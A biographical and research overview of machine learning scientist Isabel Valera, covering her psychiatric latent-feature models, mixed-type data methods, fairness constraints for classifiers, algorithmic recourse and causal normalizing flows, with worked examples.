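# Isabel Valera: her career and research, from a Madrid PhD to the machine learning chair at Saarland University

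## Who is Isabel Valera, and how did she start in machine learning?

Isabel Valera is a Spanish computer scientist who works on machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. She is a full professor of machine learning at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany. According to her university page, she is also adjunct faculty at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in the same city and a fellow of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. Much of her work concerns automated decisions about people and whether those decisions are fair, but she started with statistical models of psychiatric survey data.

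A few terms recur throughout her career. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as "will repay" and "will not repay". A latent feature is an unrecorded property that a model infers to explain patterns in the data. A Bayesian nonparametric model is a probabilistic model that infers from the data how many latent features or groups it needs. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects.

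| Date | Place | Degree or position |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Universidad Carlos III de Madrid | MSc |
| November 2014 | Universidad Carlos III de Madrid | PhD |
| From about the end of 2014 | Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, Germany | Postdoctoral researcher |
| 2017 (exact months unclear) | University of Cambridge | Postdoctoral researcher |
| By July 2018 | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen | Researcher, later or concurrently group leader |
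| Present | Saarland University | Full professor |

The dates of the two postdocs have to be inferred, because neither Valera's profile nor the Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* gives any. The one at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems almost certainly came first. In *Automatic Discovery of the Statistical Types of Variables in a Dataset*, Valera and Ghahramani (2017) give a Cambridge address for her but thank the Humboldt fellowship that funded the research while she was at that institute. Her publication list includes an early version of that paper from a 2016 workshop, and papers from 2014 onwards with Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, whose group she belonged to at the institute. She also gave a Cambridge address in June 2017, in *General Latent Feature Models for Heterogeneous Datasets* (Valera, Pradier and colleagues, 2017), and in July, in *General Latent Feature Modeling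 for Data Exploration Tasks* (Valera, Pradier and Ghahramani, 2017). A year later, she gave an address in Tübingen.

### Madrid: from radio signals to psychiatric surveys

Valera came to machine learning through signal processing. The earliest paper on her list, from August 2010, is about wireless geolocation, which means locating a radio device from the strength of its signal and the time the signal takes to arrive. Signal strength helps only if engineers know how quickly the signal fades with distance, a rate they summarise in a number called the path loss exponent. Valera and her three co-authors studied the case where engineers have only an imperfect estimate of this number. In November 2010 she co-wrote a Spanish-language paper on data mining for the annual congress of Spain's biomedical engineering society. She returned to radio location in a 2013 journal article, by which time her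 doctoral work was well under way.

Valera did her doctorate in the Signal Processing Group at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, under Fernando Pérez-Cruz. The university announced that she would defend her thesis, "Bayesian Nonparametric Modeling of Psychiatric Disorders", on 21 November 2014. Francisco Ruiz, a fellow doctoral student with the same adviser, and Carlos Blanco, a psychiatrist at Columbia University and the New York State Psychiatric Institute, were also important to her doctoral work.

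Their data came from the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions (NESARC), an American survey of drinking, drug use and mental health. Its first wave, in 2001–2002, covered 43,093 people selected to represent the US population aged 18 and over. Each person's record has 2,991 entries, most of them answers to yes-or-no questions. Many of those answers overlap, and the group wanted to condense them into a few latent features, but nobody knew how many features to look for.

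### How the Indian buffet process works

The group used the Indian buffet process, a probability distribution over tables of ones and zeros in which each row is a person, each column is a latent feature, and the number of columns has no upper limit. The name comes from an analogy with diners at a buffet, who tend to take dishes that earlier diners took and then try a few new ones.

In a small example, each of three patients has or lacks each of three features, which shift the score for one symptom. Feature A adds 1.2, B subtracts 2.4 and C adds 0.15. These weights come from slides for a talk in Sheffield by Ruiz, Valera and colleagues, who wrote *Bayesian nonparametric comorbidity analysis of psychiatric disorders* (2014).

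| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Symptom score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.05 |
| Patient 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Patient 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.35 |

For a yes-or-no question, the model has to turn scores into probabilities. It gives each possible answer a score, and the probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the answers' scores. If the numbers in the table are the scores for "yes" and the score for "no" is always zero, patient 1 has a 26% chance of the symptom, patient 2 has 54% and patient 3 has 79%.

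When a fourth patient is added, the process gives her each existing feature with a probability that depends on how many of the other patients have it, before anyone looks at her answers. Two of the other three patients have A, so her chance of having it is 2/4; for B it is 1/4 and for C it is 3/4. The number of new features she has follows a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts) with mean α/4, where α is a setting that the researcher chooses. With α = 1, her chance of having at least one new feature is about 22%, and for the thousandth patient the mean is 1/1,000. New features become rarer as the table grows but never impossible, and a finite number of patients always has a finite number of features.

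In a real study, researchers have the answers but not the ones and zeros. An algorithm called a Gibbs sampler goes through the table and redraws each one or zero based on how common the feature is and how well it would explain that person's answers. After many passes, columns that explain nothing tend to become all zeros. In *Bayesian nonparametric comorbidity analysis of psychiatric disorders*, Ruiz, Valera and colleagues (2014) tested this on 200 noisy pictures that they had composed from four base images. The sampler used as many as eleven features, but in fewer than 50 passes the first four matched the base images. The rest had fitted noise and eventually disappeared.

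### Suicide attempts and overlapping disorders

*Bayesian Nonparametric Modeling of Suicide Attempts*, by Ruiz, Valera and colleagues, was the first application. Valera presented it in December 2012 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. The group started with the 13,670 respondents who had reported a period of low mood, and picked the 20 survey questions most informative about whether a person had attempted suicide. They fitted the model to 500 people and kept another 9,500 for testing. The fitted model had seven features.

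Two of the seven separated people most sharply. Feature 4 went with "yes" answers about thoughts of suicide, a wish to die, feeling worthless and friction with other people. Feature 3 went with "no" answers to questions about suicide and with blanks elsewhere. Among the 9,500 test respondents, 7.83% had attempted suicide, but the rate varied enormously with these two features:

| Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Test respondents | Had attempted suicide |
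|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | 6,574 | 0.87% |
| Present | Present | 2,058 | 16.52% |
| Absent | Absent | 571 | 28.55% |
| Absent | Present | 297 | 61.95% |

The 297 people in the last row make up 3% of the test group and account for about a quarter of its attempts. Ruiz and colleagues proposed that researchers could use such features to set aside large low-risk groups and concentrate on the rest, but the low-risk first row still contains roughly one in thirteen of the attempts. The inputs included "thought about committing suicide" and "felt like wanted to die", so the features partly restate what respondents had already said about suicide, which makes the separation less surprising. A blank usually meant that an earlier answer had led the interviewer to skip the question, so feature 3 reflects the questionnaire's design as well as the person's state. The survey asked about past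 attempts, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method would predict future ones.

The 2014 paper, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, examined comorbidity, the occurrence of several disorders in the same person. It used data from all 43,093 respondents on 20 diagnoses, including alcohol and drug dependence, major depression, panic disorder, pathological gambling and seven personality disorders. Blanco had already analysed the same diagnoses with factor analysis, an older technique for finding hidden dimensions, and had found three correlated factors. Factor analysis requires the researcher to choose the number of factors beforehand. It also assumes that the observations are continuous and have bell-shaped distributions, which does not fit diagnoses that are either present or absent.

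The new model also arrived at three features, without having that number as an input:

- A general feature, which 7.48% of respondents had, raised the probability of every disorder.
- A second, in 3.30%, raised the probability of substance use disorders and antisocial personality disorder, which psychiatrists group together as "externalizing".
- A third, in 2.27%, did the same for mood and anxiety disorders, the "internalizing" group.

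Agreement with the earlier studies is some evidence that the pattern is real and not a product of factor analysis, although both analyses used the same survey. The results differed in that Blanco's three factors were correlated, whereas the three new features were close to independent. For instance, the general and externalizing features occurred together in 0.28% of people, close to the 0.25% expected if they were independent. Ruiz and colleagues concluded that belonging to one group of disorders does not raise the risk of belonging to another. They acknowledged that the model assumes independent features, but pointed out that the data could still have contradicted this assumption.

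A second analysis in the same paper examined the 52 criteria that psychiatrists use to identify the seven personality disorders, rather than the diagnoses. The group found ten features, six of which directly described personality disorders. One of those six covered both avoidant and dependent personality disorder. This time nearly all the features were positively correlated, and the feature for paranoid disorder had the strongest correlations. About 35% of respondents had none of the ten.

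This analysis also shows that a supposedly automatic method could need a lot of manual work. Because the problem was so large, the group used a faster approximate algorithm, capped at 25 features. They found it so sensitive to its starting point that random starts would not give good solutions, so they ran six preliminary samplers to find a suitable start. They still judged one of the ten features to be spurious. They wrote that flexible models always risk producing such features, but that these can be removed using common sense in most cases, or otherwise through further analysis by experts.

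Binary features also show only whether a patient has a condition, not how severe it is. Valera, Rodriguez Ruiz and colleagues (2016), in *Infinite Continuous Feature Model for Psychiatric Comorbidity Analysis*, let an active feature take any value up to 1, so that the model could express severity as well.

### Tables that mix numbers, counts and categories

The psychiatric models handled only categories, but most real tables mix different types of data. A survey may record age as a count, gender as a category and salary as a positive number. The usual shortcut was to treat every column as continuous, with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Valera worked on a better solution with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who had developed the Indian buffet process with Thomas Griffiths. Their first joint paper, *General Table Completion using a Bayesian Nonparametric Model*, was published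 in 2014, while she was still in Madrid and before her postdoc at Cambridge.

Their central device is a hidden Gaussian number behind every cell of the table. The person's latent features determine its average, as in the symptom scores above, and a function suited to the column then converts it into the kind of value the column holds:

- For a positive quantity such as salary, a smooth function turns any number into a positive one.
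- For a count, the same function applies and the result is rounded down.
- For ordered answers such as "never", "sometimes" and "often", thresholds cut the number line into segments, and the answer depends on the segment in which the hidden number falls.
- For unordered categories, each category has its own hidden number and the largest one wins.

Given the hidden numbers, the rest of the model is the ordinary Gaussian version, for which fast algorithms already existed. Computing time grows only linearly with the number of rows.

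Valera and Ghahramani tested the method by deleting entries from five databases and measuring how much probability it gave to the true values. The databases ranged from 1,000 German credit applicants to 43,000 NESARC respondents. The method beat two Gaussian alternatives on four of them and came slightly behind one on the fifth, a survey of internet use. It did better largely because it was consistent, while the Gaussian methods did very badly on certain columns. The test assumed that entries go missing purely by chance, which is a strong assumption for some of the uses discussed in the paper, such as surveys and clinical trials, because people often have reasons for skipping questions or dropping out.

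The method also needed someone to state each column's type. *Automatic Discovery of the Statistical Types of Variables in a Dataset*, the 2017 paper with the Humboldt acknowledgement, removed that step. Valera and Ghahramani treated every column as a weighted mixture of possible types and let the algorithm estimate the weights. On seven public datasets, with 10% of the entries held out, their method fitted better than the usual default on six and slightly worse on one.

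In the German credit data, the algorithm gave applicants' age a weight of 0.61 for "count", as one would expect. It classed their job as ordered, with a weight of 0.54, and the job categories do run from unskilled non-resident to highly qualified employee. It also classed native country as ordered in a census dataset with 41 countries, which is hard to defend. Valera and Ghahramani argued that apparent failures make sense when the data are inspected, but they did not discuss this one.

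The General Latent Feature Model combined the table-completion method with the exploratory aims of the Madrid work, and came with free software. Melanie Pradier and Maria Lomeli were co-authors, and the journal version appeared in 2020. In one demonstration, Valera and colleagues analysed data on 502 patients from a 1960s trial of the drug diethylstilbestrol against prostate cancer. Earlier studies had found that a large dose tended to lower the risk of dying from the cancer but might raise the risk of cardiovascular death. The team used five columns of four data types: cancer stage, dose level, tumour size, the level of an enzyme in the blood, and the outcome. The model summarised these columns in four latent features.

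Deep generative models, which use neural networks to produce data from hidden variables, have since replaced the weighted sums in these earlier models with far more flexible functions. Most were built for images, text or speech, where every input is of the same kind. *Handling Incomplete Heterogeneous Data using VAEs* (Nazabal, Olmos and colleagues, 2018), which Valera co-wrote from Tübingen with Ghahramani and others, adapted one such model to tables with different types of columns. A VAE, or variational autoencoder, is a pair of neural networks, one of which compresses each record into a short list of hidden numbers while the other reconstructs the record from that list. As in the earlier models, the team used a separate distribution for each type of column. They trained the model only on the entries that were present and rescaled the data so that a few columns could not dominate the training.

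Their version filled in missing values in tables of mixed data types better than competing methods, including a recent neural one. But it lacked some of what had made the earlier models attractive to psychiatrists. The researcher again has to choose the number of hidden variables, and their continuous values are harder to interpret than a feature that a patient either has or lacks.

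## How did she come to work on fair decisions and recourse?

Valera's work on fairness began at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS). She joined its new Learning in Networks group and received a two-year Humboldt fellowship for researchers from abroad, according to MPI-SWS's *Isabel Valera and Rijurekha Sen awarded Humboldt fellowships*. With Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, she mostly modelled online behaviour, such as how opinions spread on social media. The two of them wrote the fairness papers with Krishna Gummadi, a faculty member at the institute, and Muhammad Bilal Zafar, the papers' first author. Her results on fairness and recourse from Saarbrücken and Tübingen date from 2015 to 2020, so they show how her methods compared with others of that time, not with today's.

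### Fairness as a limit on training

Anti-discrimination laws typically distinguish two kinds of unfairness. Disparate treatment means that a decision depends on a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Disparate impact means that the outcomes hurt one group more than another, whatever information the decisions used. Deleting the protected attribute from the data prevents disparate treatment but not necessarily disparate impact, because other columns may be correlated with that attribute.

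In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) set out to avoid both. They presented an early version at a workshop in Lille in July 2015 and the full paper at a conference in April 2017. They measured disparate impact by the "80% rule", which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. Under this rule, a bank that approves 50% of men should approve at least 40% of women. Approval rates are hard to build into training because they change only when somebody's outcome switches between refusal and approval. A small change to the classifier often has no effect on them, so the training algorithm gets no indication of how to adjust the classifier.

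The team therefore used a substitute. A linear classifier draws a boundary through the data, and each person *i* has a signed distance *dᵢ* from it, positive on the side of approval. Let *zᵢ* be 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else, with average *z̄*. Training minimises the usual errors, but under the condition

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) dᵢ ≤ c

where *N* is the number of people and *c* is a limit that the designer chooses. The middle term is the covariance between the protected attribute and the distance to the boundary. Suppose two men have distances of 2 and 1 and two women have distances of −1 and −2. The covariance is then (−1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1)/4 = −0.75, which means that women tend to lie further towards refusal. With *c* set at 0.1, the algorithm has to find a different boundary, even at some cost in accuracy. It needs the protected attribute only during training,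 so the finished classifier also avoids disparate treatment.

Covariance is an imperfect substitute because it compares average distances rather than approvals. If both men are at 1 and the women are at 3 and −1, the covariance is zero, yet the bank approves both men and only one woman. Zafar and colleagues acknowledged that they had observed the link between covariance and the 80% rule only empirically. The link held in their two real datasets, which covered the incomes of 45,222 people and a marketing campaign to 41,188 bank clients.

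The classifier also reached equality in different ways in the two datasets. In the income data, it moved women into the favourable class and men out of it. In the bank data, where the protected group was clients aged 25 to 60, it only moved younger and older clients out, so nobody gained. This led the team to a second version, which makes outcomes as equal as possible within a set limit on lost accuracy. It can also protect chosen people from losing a favourable decision, but this lowered accuracy further for the same degree of equality.

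### Disparate mistreatment

Equal approval rates are a reasonable aim when past decisions are too biased to trust, but they can be misleading when reliable records show which decisions were right. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) proposed comparing error rates instead. They defined disparate mistreatment as unfairness in which a classifier's error rates differ between groups. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the classifier labels positive, and the false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it labels negative.

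Their illustration is about police stopping pedestrians on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. Two of the classifiers in it make these decisions:

| Pedestrian | Armed | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | Yes | Stop | Stop |
| Man 2 | Yes | Stop | No stop |
| Man 3 | No | No stop | Stop |
| Woman 1 | Yes | No stop | Stop |
| Woman 2 | No | Stop | Stop |
| Woman 3 | Yes | Stop | No stop |

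Both classifiers stop two of the three men and two of the three women, so neither has disparate impact. But A stops the only unarmed woman and not the only unarmed man, so its false positive rate is 100% for women and 0% for men. B stops both unarmed people and misses one armed person of each sex. Its error rates are therefore the same for men and women, and it has no disparate mistreatment, but it makes four mistakes while A makes two. The definition covers only how errors are distributed between groups, so a designer has to pursue accuracy as well.

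To train such classifiers, the team reused the covariance limit but counted only misclassified people. Each of them contributes their distance on the wrong side of the boundary. To equalise false positive rates, the team included only people whose true outcome is negative. The resulting training problem is harder to solve than the original, and the available algorithms do not guarantee the best solution.

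The main test used data on COMPAS, a tool that helps American judges predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found it unfair to black defendants. Zafar and colleagues took ProPublica's records of 5,278 black and white offenders in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 52% of the black offenders and 39% of the white offenders had reoffended. Zafar and colleagues trained their own classifier, separate from COMPAS, on age group, sex, race, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, then retrained it with limits on both kinds of error.

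| | Without limits | With both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.8% | 66.1% |
| False positive rate, black minus white | 18 points (35% and 17%) | 3 points |
| False negative rate, black minus white | −30 points (31% and 61%) | −11 points |

Without the limits, the classifier labelled black people who did not reoffend as future offenders twice as often as white people who did not reoffend. The limits removed most of that gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Accuracy was already modest, though, since predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right 53% of the time.

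The new method did not clearly outperform the alternatives in this experiment. A simple alternative, which penalised errors on the disadvantaged group more heavily, did about as well, with 66.0% accuracy and gaps of 1 and −9 points, though it did much worse on some artificial data. Moritz Hardt and colleagues had independently proposed an equivalent standard, which they met by setting different thresholds for each group after training. Their method almost eliminated both gaps but reduced accuracy to 64.5%. All the methods used race as an input in this test, so they did not avoid disparate treatment. On artificial data, the team's method could work without the protected attribute, but it lost roughly another five points of accuracy.

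When groups reoffend at different rates, as they did here, it is in general mathematically impossible for an imperfect classifier to equalise both error rates across groups and also make its predictions equally reliable for each group. Somebody has to choose which errors matter most. Zafar and colleagues suggested that false positives may matter more in bail decisions, where they can mean jailing an innocent person, and false negatives in lending, where they mean refusing people who would have repaid.

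The paper received a Best Paper Award Honorable Mention at the World Wide Web Conference in Perth in April 2017. Later that year the four collaborators, now with Adrian Weller, questioned whether equality was always the right aim, because it can leave every group worse off. MPI-SWS's *Teaching machine learning algorithms to be fair* (2017) describes their two alternatives. Under "preferred treatment", a classifier may use the protected attribute as long as no group would do better by presenting itself as another. Under "preferred impact", approval rates may differ as long as every group gets more favourable decisions than it would under equal rates. In tests on predicting crime, both accuracy and the groups' benefits increased. Whether that is fairer depends on whether one cares more about how well each group does or about the gap between groups.

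### Her own group in Tübingen

Valera, who also had a postdoc at Cambridge, probably arrived at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen in the second half of 2017, since she said in 2019 that she had been there almost two years. She led a research group in Bernhard Schölkopf's Empirical Inference department, and on 1 July 2019 she took charge of a new independent group, Probabilistic Learning. These details come from *Isabel Valera leitet die neue unabhängige Forschungsgruppe Probabilistic Learning am MPI-IS*, an announcement by Cyber Valley, a regional AI research network. She had recently won funding from the German Research Foundation through the University of Tübingen's Cluster of Excellence in machine learning, and she held a Minerva Fast Track fellowship, which the Max Planck Society awards to support women in science.

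The group's stated aim was to develop flexible, robust and fair methods. Flexible methods can handle mixed types of data and data collected over time, and developing them continued her work from Madrid and Cambridge. Robust methods indicate how certain a prediction is. Cyber Valley reported that Valera wanted to translate what lawyers consider fair into mathematical formulas. The group concentrated on decisions with serious consequences, such as hiring, bail and lending.

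### Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision

When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person may want to know what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation describes how the person's data would have to differ for the decision to change, for example "with $5,000 more in savings, you would have got the loan". The nearest counterfactual explanation is the one that requires the smallest difference. Earlier search methods either worked only for certain kinds of classifier or could not guarantee finding it.

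Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, used tools that computer scientists had developed to verify software. Amir-Hossein Karimi, the first author, worked with Valera in Tübingen on a series of papers on this subject. Their method, MACE, which they presented at a conference in 2020, works as follows:

1. It converts the classifier into a logical formula that is true when a given set of data leads to a given decision.
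2. It adds a formula for distance, scaled from 0 to 1, and any restrictions, such as "age must not decrease".
3. It asks a solver, a program that checks whether a formula can be true, whether any data within distance 0.5 would reverse the decision.
4. If so, it tries 0.25, and if not, 0.75. It continues halving the interval until the answer is precise enough.

Ten questions pin down the smallest distance to within 0.001. When the solver answers "no", it has proved that no closer explanation exists.

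Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on four kinds of classifier and three datasets, with 500 people who had received an unfavourable prediction in each test. It found an explanation for everyone, as its design guarantees. One competitor found plausible explanations for at most 18% of people in the income data. When competing methods did find an explanation, MACE's was on average 70% closer in the income data, 75% in the credit data and 21% in the COMPAS data. But the only neural network they tested was tiny, with two layers of ten units, and they left larger models to future work. The method's speed also depends on the solver.

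The search can also show what a classifier relies on. For one classifier trained on the income data, between 13% and 84% of the nearest explanations changed the person's age, depending on how the team measured distance. Many required the person to become younger. When the team ruled out changes in age, the average distance doubled on one measure, which suggests that the classifier depended heavily on age.

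In another example, a classifier predicted that a man with a $370 bill, of which he had paid $40, would default on his loan. MACE produced several alternatives. He could pay $1,448 with almost the same bill, pay $1,241 and reduce the bill to zero, or pay only $390 with a zero bill and a graduate degree. The last option assumes that he could get a degree without any effect on his income or spending.

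### Why an explanation can be bad advice

Algorithmic recourse means actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argued that a counterfactual explanation describes the circumstances a person needs to reach, but not the actions that would achieve them. Changing one variable usually changes others, and recommendations that don't account for this can involve unnecessary effort or fail.

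In their example, a bank grants a loan if an applicant's salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000 and is $25,000 short. Explanations that treat the two variables as independent offer two ways to close the gap:

- Raising the salary to $100,000, an increase of 33%, gives 100,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 225,000.
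- Raising the balance to $30,000, an increase of 20%, gives 75,000 + 5 × 30,000 = 225,000.

But if people in this situation save 30% of their salary, each extra dollar of salary adds 1 to the score directly and another 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 through savings. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, since it takes the balance to $28,000 and the score to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The salary rises by 13.3%, which Karimi and colleagues give as 14%. By their measure, this takes about half as much effort as raising the balance directly.

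The calculation has three steps. The first is to work out how much of this person's balance the salary doesn't explain. 30% of the salary is $22,500, so the other $2,500 comes from something else. The second step is to set the salary to its new value, and the third is to recalculate everything that depends on it while keeping the $2,500 fixed. Karimi and colleagues searched for the set of actions that would reverse the decision with the least effort, once these knock-on effects were included.

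Ignoring the effects can also make a recommendation fail. In a second example, an agricultural team wants a higher yield from a rice paddy, and an explanation recommends higher ground. But higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield may not change.

The researchers also tried their approach on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom a classifier considered a risky customer, the ordinary explanation amounted to waiting six years, while theirs was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which they calculated as 42% less effort. Across 50 such people, the older approach required on average 39% more effort with one type of classifier and 65% more with another. These figures assume that the causal model is correct. If it is, the new approach can never require more effort than the old one, so the experiment only measured the size of the advantage.

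### What if nobody knows the causes?

The assumption is a serious weakness, and Karimi and colleagues acknowledged that the true causal model is "rarely known". Such a model combines a causal graph with equations for how much each variable affects the others. The researchers replied that any recommendation for action depends on causal assumptions, and that older recommendations rely on the unstated assumption that the variables do not affect each other or that people can hold them fixed without effort.

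In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) began by proving that, without knowing the true equations, nobody can in general guarantee recourse through an action that affects other variables, however much data they have. The proof uses two models that give the same results in every experiment. In a simplified version, a hidden dial is equally likely to point to any number from 0 to 10. In one model a person's score equals the number on the dial, and in the other it equals 10 minus that number. Both models produce the same spread of scores across a population, but for a person whose dial points to 0, the first predicts a score of 0 and the second a score of 10.

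They then developed two methods that aim for a high probability of approval instead of a guarantee. The first averages the predictions of many possible equations that fit the data. It recommends the action that takes the least effort among those whose expected probability of approval exceeds 50% by a safety margin, which is larger when the predictions are more uncertain. It assumes that unrecorded influences only add bell-shaped noise. The second method assumes nothing about the equations and estimates how an action would affect similar people on average, so its advice is less individual. In tests on artificial and partly artificial loan data, both gave more reliable recommendations than methods that relied on a single estimated model.

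The reply handles unknown equations but not an unknown graph. Both methods require an expert to draw the graph correctly, and both assume no hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that influence both a cause and its supposed effect. For example, a person's income and savings might both depend on family wealth, which a bank may not record. The original recourse paper also assumed that the causal rules stay the same over time, but a person may need months or years to follow a recommendation. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) examines this problem and cites three of Valera's papers with Karimi.

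### Learning from people who were refused

The fairness constraints and the recourse methods start from an existing dataset. In lending and bail, however, outcomes are known only for people who received a favourable decision. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), which Valera co-wrote, showed how this can make an early mistake permanent. In its model, a bank gains 1 − *c* from a loan that the customer repays and loses *c* from one that the customer does not, where *c* reflects the bank's costs. Suppose *c* is 0.6 and 70% of a group would repay. Lending to them would earn 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1 per loan on average. If the bank's first classifier wrongly estimates that only 50% would repay,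 the bank expects a loss and refuses them all. It then collects no repayment data about the group, so retraining the classifier on the bank's records provides no evidence to correct the error. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that a rule can be optimal on such records but worse in reality than the best available rule.

They proposed "learning to decide" instead of "learning to predict". The bank approves each applicant with some probability, so it keeps learning about people whom a fixed threshold would exclude. The algorithm adjusts these probabilities to increase profit, with a penalty if one group's approval rate differs from another's. It also corrects for the effect of earlier decisions on who is in the data. In experiments on artificial and real data, this approach was more profitable and fairer than learning to predict.

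The drawback is that chance affects individual decisions. Two identical applicants can receive different answers, and some people get loans they cannot repay. In bail decisions, the same approach would mean releasing some defendants the model classifies as dangerous, to check whether its predictions are right.

In the abstract of her February 2021 talk, published by the German research centre CPEC (2021), Valera called existing solutions for fairness and explanation "still far from being perfect". She argued that researchers need to consider the whole life of an algorithm, from data collection to real-world use.

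## What has she built at Saarland University?

Valera became Professor of Machine Learning at Saarland University in April 2020, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Saarbrücken computer science wants to convince professors Maggio and Valera to stay*. TU Dortmund later made her an offer, and her colleague Martina Maggio had one from Lund. About 90 students and colleagues held a torchlight procession, an old custom of the department, to persuade them both to stay. The announcement is undated but mentions the ERC grant that Valera won in 2021. She is still in Saarbrücken.

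Alongside her professorship, she holds an adjunct post at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, where she had been a postdoc. She is also on the faculty of IMPRS-TRUST, a Max Planck research school for doctoral students.

### The group and its graduates

Saarland University divides the group's work into fair, interpretable and robust machine learning. The first two continue Valera's research on discrimination and recourse. Besides Valera, the university's page lists eleven members with offices and four people without, who have probably left. Three of those four have doctorates: Pablo Sánchez-Martín, Adrián Javaloy and Amir-Hossein Karimi, her co-author on recourse.

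Javaloy worked at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen before he completed his doctorate with Valera in Saarbrücken. He is now a postdoc at the University of Edinburgh, where he works with Antonio Vergari on reliable probabilistic machine learning.

Some of his work with Valera was on networks that learn several tasks at once. At each training step, every task has a gradient, which indicates how to change the network's parameters to improve that task. If one task's gradient would raise a shared parameter by 3 and another's would lower it by 1, their sum raises it by 2 and the second task gets worse. Their method RotoGrad (2022) makes the gradients more alike in size and direction. With Maryam Meghdadi, they found the same conflict in models that learn from images and captions together. These models tend to reproduce the image and neglect the caption. The results improved when they applied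 remedies for conflicting gradients to the affected parts of the network.

### Her role in research networks

In *Project Details*, the German Research Foundation (DFG) lists Valera as head of two projects on explanation and planning. Both are part of CPEC, a centre where about 80 researchers work on software that can explain its own behaviour. She also supervises students in a research training group that combines neural networks with components people can interpret. According to Saarland University's *Funded Projects*, the group trains 24 doctoral students under 14 professors.

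The largest recent addition is "Reasonable Artificial Intelligence", a Cluster of Excellence led by TU Darmstadt. Clusters of Excellence are research programmes that Germany's federal and state governments fund through a national competition. TU Darmstadt (2025) announced the approval on 22 May 2025. Valera is an external scientist on the core team, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Isabel Valera involved in the Cluster of Excellence “Reasonable Artificial Intelligence”* (2025). The cluster aims to develop AI that needs less data and computing power, keeps learning after its initial training and has better common sense. Exzellenzstrategie, the competition's website, illustrates the problem with programs that can beat the world champion at Go yet lose to simple tricks.

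Within ELLIS, Valera belongs to the Saarbrücken unit and the Robust Machine Learning research programme. She appears as a Scholar in an older listing, but she was already a Fellow at the time of the torchlight procession. In ELLIS's *Spotlight on Isabel Valera* (2025), part of a campaign about women in the network, she said the field needs to make women more visible in order to inspire new generations.

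She was also program co-chair of two machine learning conferences, ECML PKDD 2020 and AISTATS 2022. Program chairs organise the review of submissions and make the final decisions on acceptance, usually on the advice of area chairs. The role is important because machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. At NeurIPS 2024 she was diversity, inclusion and accessibility chair, a role concerned with who can take part.

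### Learning the equations behind a causal graph

Her earlier work on recourse needed causal equations that researchers rarely know. In *Causal normalizing flows*, Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023) showed how a single neural network could learn such equations from observational data, meaning records of what happened without any experiment. The researcher must also supply a causal graph, or at least an order in which causes come before their effects.

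The paper has a small example with three variables:

- *x₁* = *u₁*
- *x₂* = 2*x₁* + *u₂*
- *x₃* = 3*x₂* + *u₃*

Each *u* stands for everything unrecorded that affects one variable. Suppose a person has *x₁* = 1, *x₂* = 3 and *x₃* = 10. Solving the equations for the *u* values gives *u₁* = 1, *u₂* = 3 − 2 = 1 and *u₃* = 10 − 9 = 1. If *x₁* had been 2, with *u₂* and *u₃* unchanged, *x₂* would have been 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 and *x₃* would have been 3 × 5 + 1 = 16.

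A normalizing flow is a neural network that can run in both directions like this. It converts each record into hidden values with a simple, known distribution, and it can convert them back without losing anything. The simplest version calculates

*uᵢ* = *μᵢ* + exp(*sᵢ*) × *xᵢ*

where the network chooses the shift *μᵢ* and the scale *sᵢ*. The graph determines what the network can use to choose them. The researchers cut every connection that does not correspond to an arrow, so that *μᵢ* and *sᵢ* depend only on the direct causes of *xᵢ*. In the example, the correct solution for *x₂* is a shift of −2*x₁* and a scale of 0, which gives *u₂* = *x₂* − 2*x₁*. Because an exponential is always positive, a higher *xᵢ* always means a higher *uᵢ*, and the calculation is reversible.

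Training adjusts the network to make the observed records as probable as possible. In this simple version, the logarithm of a record's probability density is the sum, over all variables, of *sᵢ* and the log-density of *uᵢ*. The *sᵢ* term accounts for how much the conversion stretches or compresses the data.

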